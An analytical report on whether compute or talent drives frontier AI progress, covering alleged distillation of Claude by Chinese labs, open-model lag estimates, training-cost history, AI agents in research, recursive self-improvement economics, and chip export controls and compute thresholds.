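*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told American senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had made nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. In September, Anthropic raised the figure to more than 151 million for May to July alone and named at least seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Alibaba allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to every request, then trained Qwen models on the result. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them.

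American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September. They called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry replied that such claims have "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't respond. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese developer SenseTime. He said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later included SenseTime in its list of seven laboratories.

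Distillation is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to blame distillation for its competitors' progress, and outsiders can't see the account records behind its claims. It also supports export controls, and argues that much of China's progress came from American models and so doesn't show that the controls are ineffective.

In some cases, the amount of data is large enough to matter. If an exchange averages 10,000 tokens, as Nathan Lambert suggests, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges come to 1.5 trillion tokens, hundreds of times what DeepSeek used to train R1's distilled versions. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of what it used for those versions. Unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude's answers can't explain much of DeepSeek's success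 up to then.

### How far behind the followers are

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The time since that date is the lag. It averaged four months from January to May 2026, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as level with a closed model if it beats it in just 5% of resampled versions of the test results. If the open model must have the higher score, the average lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

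This is also a fair measure of how far Chinese developers trail American ones. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly more than Alibaba's best closed model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi, scored 159.4.

*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs WeirdML, measures how long after a closed model the first open one reaches each score on 17 benchmarks. The lag is 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily obtain. The true lag on private benchmarks may be shorter, because testers often run open models through outside providers to keep the questions private, and faulty set-ups there can lower the scores. Some developers of closed models may also have seen parts of the private tests.

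*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compares models on cyber attacks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a four-month-old closed model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis' index to measure the lag.

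| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Public benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| AISI's cyber tests, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Private benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |

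The measures show different trends. AISI found that the lag in cyber capabilities, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed, while the WeirdML team found that the gap in general capabilities has been growing since R1. A lag in months can also make followers look closer than they are. On Artificial Analysis' index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model was already nine points ahead.

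### Whether copying can make up for a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up for the shortfall. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or use the leaders' models, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect poorer companies to invent faster, because richer ones can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Richer companies can also copy poorer ones. Copying takes time, since even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. Economists have found that when other firms in a field raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold gap, though market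 value is a poor stand-in for efficiency.

That leaves distillation, which clearly favours followers. If it cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of three, a tenfold compute gap becomes roughly threefold. At the slope Mertens and colleagues found, a threefold disadvantage lowers a score from 50% to 41%, while a tenfold one lowers it to 31%. Epoch AI's conclusion is plausible, but its weakest step is the one about invention, because the richest companies' discoveries reflect their researchers as well as their compute.

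Chinese developers' short lag might seem to refute this argument. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet the best Chinese models were only months behind. But in a field that moves this fast, a lag of months is about what a tenfold gap should produce. Suppose that both companies triple their compute every year and that capability depends only on effective compute. The follower then reaches the leader's level after this many years:

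delay = (g + a × d) ÷ (a + c)

Here g is the base-10 logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, so it is 1 for a tenfold gap. a and c are the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and in compute, also as logarithms, and d is how many years after the leader the follower gets each method. The table uses Anson Ho's best guess for efficiency growth and both ends of his range.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equal compute, methods six months late | A tenth of the compute, methods at once | A tenth of the compute, methods six months late |
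|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.3 months | 15.4 months | 17.7 months |
| 10× | 4.1 months | 8.1 months | 12.2 months |
| 50× | 4.7 months | 5.5 months | 10.2 months |

By Ho's best guess, having a tenth of the compute delays a follower twice as much as getting every method half a year late. With both disadvantages, the follower trails by a year. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce that to about eight months, which is within the range found on the private benchmarks. The inputs are too uncertain for this calculation to prove much, and Ho's rate may already include some gains from distillation. But it shows that a company can stay a few months behind indefinitely without a realistic chance of taking the lead.

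### Other explanations for the short lag

The leaders' extra compute may help them less than it seems, because some of them use it inefficiently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, about 86 times as much as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher six months later. But Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored higher and, by Epoch AI's speculative estimate, used about an eighth of the compute.

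GPT-5 is therefore a better comparison. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, used about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and scored within two points of it. At Ho's rate, general progress over those months accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of nearly four must have come from Moonshot's own good work, distillation or tuning for the benchmarks.

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that tuning makes open models look several months closer to the frontier than they are, a larger effect than that of most of the claimed breakthroughs. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the best open models have become useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue, whereas hardly anyone had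 used R1 for valuable work.

Leading companies also have models that the public indexes leave out. For example, Epoch AI's data include an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematicians but give it no score. If such systems are much stronger than the ones on sale, the measured lag is too short, though nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Tuning also makes the measured lag too short, so the higher estimates are probably more accurate.

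### What stays secret longest

The cases above suggest that rivals first learn that something works and roughly how. Details of the training procedure take longer to spread, as the gap between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 shows. We have no good measurements for other kinds of know-how, but training data and reinforcement learning tasks are probably among the best-kept secrets, because a company can sell access to a model for years without showing them to anyone, and a competitor can't get the whole collection by hiring one person.

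Even these secrets are starting to leak indirectly, because a follower can use the leader's model to write new tasks instead of obtaining the leader's own. Anthropic reports that some of the companies it accused used Claude to grade their own models' answers, and that distillers also use models like Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. Infobae reports that Alibaba allegedly used Claude to help build training software.

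Some techniques are still hard to copy from outside because they require the large model itself. Meta trained some smaller Llama 4 models alongside a much bigger one that was itself still in training, and they learned from it on all the same data. An outside customer can't do this with a few million requests. Companies can also use their best models for their own research before anyone else has access to them. Epoch AI thinks the resulting advantage is noticeable but not yet decisive, and expects it to grow over the next few years. The advantage depends on compute as well as secrecy, since a rival that stole the model would still need enough chips to run it.

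## How the balance changed from 2012 to 2026

In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto changed the direction of AI research with two graphics chips. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters, to sort images into a thousand categories. They needed very efficient code and 1.2 million images that other people had already labelled, but not much computing power.

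Compute was still cheap in 2017, when eight researchers introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. The run would cost about $2,000 at $3 per chip-hour, the top of the range that Denain and Wu used for much newer chips.

By 2020 a leading language model cost millions of dollars. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, put the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at $4 million and counted 25 contributors. For GPT-4, they put the cost at $90 million and counted 284 contributors.

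| Year | Project | People | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 3 authors | 2 graphics chips |
| 2017 | Transformer | 8 authors | 8 chips for 3.5 days |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 25 contributors | $4 million |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 284 contributors | $90 million |
| 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | More than 100 authors | $0.3 million, plus $5.6 million for V3 |
| 2026 | Anthropic, whole company | About 5,300 employees | $9.9 billion in the third quarter |

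The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the others. DeepSeek's figures leave out most of its experiments, while Anthropic's include sales staff and the compute used to serve customers.

In 2012, the AlexNet team had fewer chips than members. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. In March 2026 it had around 4,500 employees, according to Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. That is nearly 400 H100 equivalents per employee, including the many who do no research.

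### Staff as a share of a model's cost

Staff remained a large part of the cost of developing models even as the number of chips grew rapidly. Cottier and colleagues studied GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost with stock included, and roughly a fifth to a third without it. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%.

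The estimate of staff costs is the number of listed contributors multiplied by the share of their time that each probably spent on the model, the length of the project and a typical cost per person. The median estimate of that last figure was $330,000 a year for a full-time employee. The hardware figure is the value that chips lose while a company uses them, which is much less than the purchase price. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, but the chips for it cost about $800 million to buy, so a company needed far more capital than the cost of the run suggests.

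Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of contributors grew 11-fold and the hardware cost grew 22-fold, but Cottier and colleagues found that staff's share of the cost hardly changed. If that pattern held more widely, it would suggest an elasticity of substitution between staff and compute near 1, at which companies keep the same budget split as compute gets cheaper. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 also fit this pattern, with staff making up 35% of its combined spending on staff and R&D compute.

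But the estimates are too rough to determine the elasticity. Cottier and colleagues used the same range of pay for OpenAI in 2020 as for later projects, so their figures can't show whether researchers became more expensive. They also warn that the range may be unreliable for the company's early years. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent a fifth of their time on the project. Gemini Ultra's paper lists 941 contributors, which helps explain why that model has the highest staff share.

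They also assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies a factor of about ten. For GPT-4, the factor was 2.25, with $90 million for all development compute and $40 million for the final run. If staff make up a third of a model's cost at that factor, raising it to ten would cut their share to about 10%. However, Denain and Wu count all of OpenAI's research, including work on future models, so a fair comparison must also count all of its researchers.

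### From Chinchilla to reasoning models

Larger budgets made good research more valuable. DeepMind's Chinchilla correction of 2022 cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7 at the scale Gundlach and colleagues considered. Without a saving of that size, a $40 million training run would cost about $110 million more, enough to pay for more than 300 years of a researcher's time at the median cost above. The same saving on the $2,000 transformer run would have been about $5,000.

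DeepMind published the finding, so its competitors could save as much as it did. Tadepalli lists the correction among the easy gains that AI research has already used up, which is one reason each further improvement takes more effort.

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, changed what companies buy compute for. The first reinforcement learning runs were cheap, judging by R1's reported cost, but someone had to work out the method, write the practice tasks and build the software to run them, so the change created more work for skilled staff as well as more demand for chips.

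The most expensive final runs have since become a smaller part of total compute spending. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. It roughly doubled each year, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold yearly growth Cottier and colleagues found for 2016 to 2023. Anthropic's compute spending grew about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic started from a small base, and outsiders know little about recent training runs, so the true difference in growth may be smaller. But these figures are consistent with a shift in spending towards experiments, customers and AI agents.

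### Headcount against chips

AI companies have hired almost as fast as the world has added chips. The Information reported that in 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had 5,300 employees in September 2026, so its staff has nearly tripled each year since 2023, while OpenAI's has roughly doubled.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly staff growth of 2-fold for OpenAI, 2.4-fold for Anthropic and 1.4-fold for DeepMind. It also gives rates based on Epoch AI's staff counts, which are 1.7-fold for OpenAI and 3-fold for Anthropic. These rates can't last, because at 3-fold a year Anthropic would have 9.4 million employees in 2033.

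Emberson explains in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the usual figure for chip growth, 3.3-fold a year, is the trend since 2022 in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. If staff grow two- to threefold a year, compute per employee rises by between 10% and 65% a year. But Epoch AI now estimates that chip growth slowed from about 6-fold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the newer rate, with the same staff growth, compute per employee could be rising by up to 25% a year or falling by up to 17%.

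This comparison sets the world's chips against the staff of a few companies, whose headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI companies* points out that OpenAI's total includes support staff whose equivalents at Google may work outside DeepMind. Spending at a single company is easier to interpret. Anthropic spent about $2.3 million on compute per employee in 2023, based on the average of its headcount at the start and end of the year, and now spends at an annual rate of $7.5 million per employee. Much of that increase goes to serving customers, but Anthropic's compute spending has still grown faster than its staff.

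### Whether high pay and scarce chips have the same cause

Meta's enormous pay offers and Anthropic's expensive short-term compute leases could both result from companies expecting to earn more from better models. If a company thinks an improvement will bring in twice as much money as before, another researcher and another chip each become worth twice as much to it, whichever input is limiting. High pay and expensive leases therefore don't prove a shortage of talent or compute.

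A chip shortage that began with supply should lower the pay that companies offer researchers, because in Whitfill and Wu's formula a company with fewer chips gets less out of each additional researcher. Yet Anthropic recorded nearly eight times as much stock-based pay in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, while its staff grew less than threefold. Stock costs are an imperfect measure of what a company offers new recruits, but they point towards rising demand for both researchers and chips. Chip sales were also growing quickly, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described demand as outstripping supply in November 2026.

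The chip shortage may end before the talent shortage, because chip supply can grow faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the chips that Broadcom shipped for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of people who have led a frontier training run can't grow that fast. When companies bid more for those people, they mostly raise their pay instead of increasing their number. Star researchers could therefore stay very expensive even at a company that would gain just as much from spending the money on chips.

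### AI systems as research labour

Companies now use some of their chips to run AI agents that do research work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an OpenAI report that the share of the company's research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Agents now use chips that could otherwise run experiments.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided this work into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and hasn't published the ratings for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check the result.

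Automating a large share of research tasks may produce only a modest speedup. Suppose the tasks Claude leads took no human time, and that research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions. The same staff would still have to do the other 74% of the work, so they could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as much research. Claude also helps with that remaining work, so the total gain could be larger.

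OpenAI made a similar claim the same month. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

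A researcher who costs $330,000 a year costs about $1,300 per working day. By that measure, the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher, and the heaviest users' agents cost more than five times as much. Both ratios are probably too high, because OpenAI probably pays its researchers more than this and runs the agents for less than the customer price. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median daily cost of a researcher's agents rose from close to zero in February to about $150 in June. He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI found that spending on agents had recently been doubling about once a month.

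OpenAI also measured how long the agents ran. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. This isn't equivalent to adding three researchers, because people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The agents were especially good at fixing problems with research software, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because fewer researchers came.

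These changes favour companies with a lot of compute, because they can now buy ordinary engineering work by the hour without recruiting anyone. The supply of AI labour can also grow faster than that of chips. Epoch AI estimates that worldwide capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work.

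### Whether progress has sped up

General capability scores show no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement so far. If all this labour had transformed research, models should be improving much faster. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September. That is about 18 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 since late 2024 and the 28 that a doubling would require.

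Two scores are too few to rule out a smaller acceleration, and it may be too early to see a large one. The heaviest use of agents began in the summer, after OpenAI had done most of the work on Astra. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to grow more slowly than its measures of agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company had also bought many more chips, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

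### The feedback loop

Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI labour would be enough to keep progress accelerating without any more researchers or chips. A better model makes research more productive, the extra research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms produce a better model. Progress accelerates by itself if each improvement leads to another that is larger than the first. Their condition is

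r × e × c > 1

The first factor, r, is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. The second, e, is the proportional increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third, c, is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold (one unit on the natural log scale).

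Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown about threefold a year. They estimate c at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and training compute. The condition therefore holds if e is greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

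One estimate puts the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point of model improvement. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement from outside the feedback loop would lead to another 0.6 points, then about 0.3, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first. The feedback would speed up progress but would not sustain it.

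Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The research organisation METR surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If staff had made the whole fourfold gain in the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

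The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. The following figures keep the other inputs the same:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

If Ho is right, the 9% estimate is already above the threshold. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He finds that progress sustains itself only if AI takes over research tasks quickly enough and each chip supplies AI labour more and more efficiently. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says shouldn't be read as a probability. Uncertainty about efficiency gains affected the result more than everything else combined.

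Neither calculation rules out experiments becoming the bottleneck. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that e could fall if a shortage of chips delays tests of the ideas that extra AI labour produces.

### Trials that vary labour and compute separately

Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company randomly vary how much research labour and experiment compute each of its teams gets. Ho and Whitfill had earlier proposed varying only compute. Varying both would show how much each adds by itself and whether more of one makes the other more useful. Because this trial would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

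Using agents instead of people would make the trial cheaper and more informative. Doubling a team's labour would raise its research effort by nearly the same amount whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes, so a company would need many teams to tell which they are. Ten times the labour would make the difference much clearer, and a company can give a team ten times as many agents in an afternoon. However, the trial would measure how well today's agents make up for missing chips, and experienced researchers might make up for them better by choosing fewer, more useful experiments.

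On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. The following week, the number of chips its researchers used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Use on other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so a lack of ideas wasn't what limited them in the short run. But OpenAI's figures measure only chip use, and the replacement experiments may have taught the researchers much less than the ones they had to stop.

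## What each view implies for governing AI

Governments that want to slow a rival or monitor their own companies can try to control chips or people. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that compute is more governable than algorithms or data. Few companies can make advanced chips, each chip does a known number of operations a second, and a large cluster needs a visible building and power supply. Ideas are harder to control because they can spread through a single paper or conversation, and researchers take them along when they change employers. Researchers also have rights that limit what a decent government can do to stop them from leaving.

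None of this shows that compute is what limits a rival. A government may control chips simply because it can.

### Chip controls on China

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened the controls. BIS now reviews exports from the United States case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000. The H200, which is an H100 with more memory, qualifies for this review, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips don't. BIS still presumes it will refuse re-exports from other countries and sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad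 (Federal Register, 2026).

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the other conditions. Shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million.

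Many of these chips never reached their buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, because the Chinese government restricts imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips. Chinese leaders seem willing to accept less compute now in return for a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

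BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, extends US export controls to rented chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to compute above a limit of 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* equates that limit to about 760 H100s. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

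The rule targets data centres and also makes them a source of information about their customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping anything.

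ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute by renting it abroad. Rented clusters make up about a third (1.2 million H100 equivalents) of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. Each additional tenth of the rented compute that the rule stops would put China's frontier compute a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, BIS would have to stop more than half of the rented compute to gain the six months in the article's title.

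The rule's effect will depend on enforcement and on several gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. It also exempts recommender systems, and the company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Smaller clusters are useful too, since a company at the 760-chip limit could repeat the 2.788 million chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months.

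Smuggling is another weakness of export controls. American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a former OpenAI researcher claims four Chinese developers trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which they can't legally import. If the claim is true, estimates of how well these developers do without good chips are too high.

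Controls on finished chips may also lose their force as China learns to make its own. China imported about 90 advanced lithography machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and Brown thinks that at this rate it could come close to American levels of AI chip production within a decade. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies:

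| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals that let China rent American compute | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12× | 17× | 5× |

American policy makes a large difference if Chinese production grows slowly, but a much smaller one if it grows quickly. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two policies.

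### Training-compute thresholds

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need oversight. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required licences to export the weights (trained parameters) of certain closed models trained above a compute threshold. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives that threshold as 10²⁶ operations. BIS never enforced the framework, and the November rule abolished it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the control on model weights was abolished too.

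Other compute thresholds remain. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and regulators can also designate models below that threshold.

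A fixed threshold covers less and less of what worried lawmakers in the first place. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model three years later with a twenty-seventh of the compute:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed three years later | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1/8 |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1/27 |
| 10× | 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,000 |

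The middle figure is close to what DeepSeek used for V3's final run, which cost $5.6 million at rental prices. Thousands of firms could then afford a capability that only the richest companies could afford when lawmakers set the threshold. Cheaper chips speed this up. CNAS, an American think tank, estimates that the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about fourfold a year, or 1,000-fold in five years.

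A single threshold can't track both a fixed level of danger and the frontier, which keeps moving. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year, but they would then regulate many more developers, including some whose models pose no danger. If they leave it unchanged, ordinary models will eventually cross it as budgets grow, which is a problem if they mean to watch only the frontier.

The thresholds already miss important models. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below Europe's threshold, although post-training may have pushed the total above it.

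A rule that counts only the final run also ignores the experiments that take most of the research money, so a company could do a great deal of frontier research without any single run reaching the threshold. Distillation is even harder to catch. Fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of R1's output takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/300,000 of California's threshold. Europe's law says developers should count the compute they use to generate synthetic data, but not the compute used to train the model that generates it.

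Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose monitoring all of a company's chips instead. Developers would regularly disclose how much compute goes to customers, safety work and capabilities research, and independent auditors would check the figures. A government could then cap the share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would cover experiments as well as final training runs. However, auditors would need to distinguish capabilities research from safety research, and companies would have an incentive to label borderline work as safety.

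### Where leading researchers train and work

If talent matters more than compute, immigration policy may affect AI progress more than export controls do. The Indian Express reports figures from the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the research group MacroPolo, which covers authors at three leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. China educated 38% of the top researchers, and 72% of those now work in the United States, which amounts to more than a quarter of the world's top AI researchers. Only 11% of the researchers educated in China still work there, compared with 80% of those educated in the United States.

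These figures need caution. The newspaper's breakdown of where Indian researchers went adds up to 145%. It also reports that the share staying in China fell from 16% in 2019, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says more and more top researchers are staying there to work. Conference authors are also a poor sample of frontier laboratories' staff, because those laboratories publish little.

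American policy has become less welcoming to foreign talent. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students. That September President Trump ordered a $100,000 payment for new H-1B visa applications for skilled workers from abroad. An average Anthropic employee costs about that much every month, so the payment would hardly deter a frontier laboratory, but for a university it can exceed a junior researcher's annual salary. The policy therefore does the most damage while future top researchers are still students or postdocs, and its effect on frontier AI could take years to show.

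China has done the opposite and made it harder to leave. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that Beijing began restricting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek earlier in 2026. In September, officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also need approval, even for short trips. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules, in effect since 15 September, allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to "industrial or technological security".

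Beijing evidently thinks its researchers have knowledge worth keeping in the country. But the policy could drive away the people it is meant to keep. Bloomberg notes that ambitious engineers may have to choose earlier in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. Someone who leaves at 22 takes fewer secrets than someone who leaves later, but China loses decades of their work.

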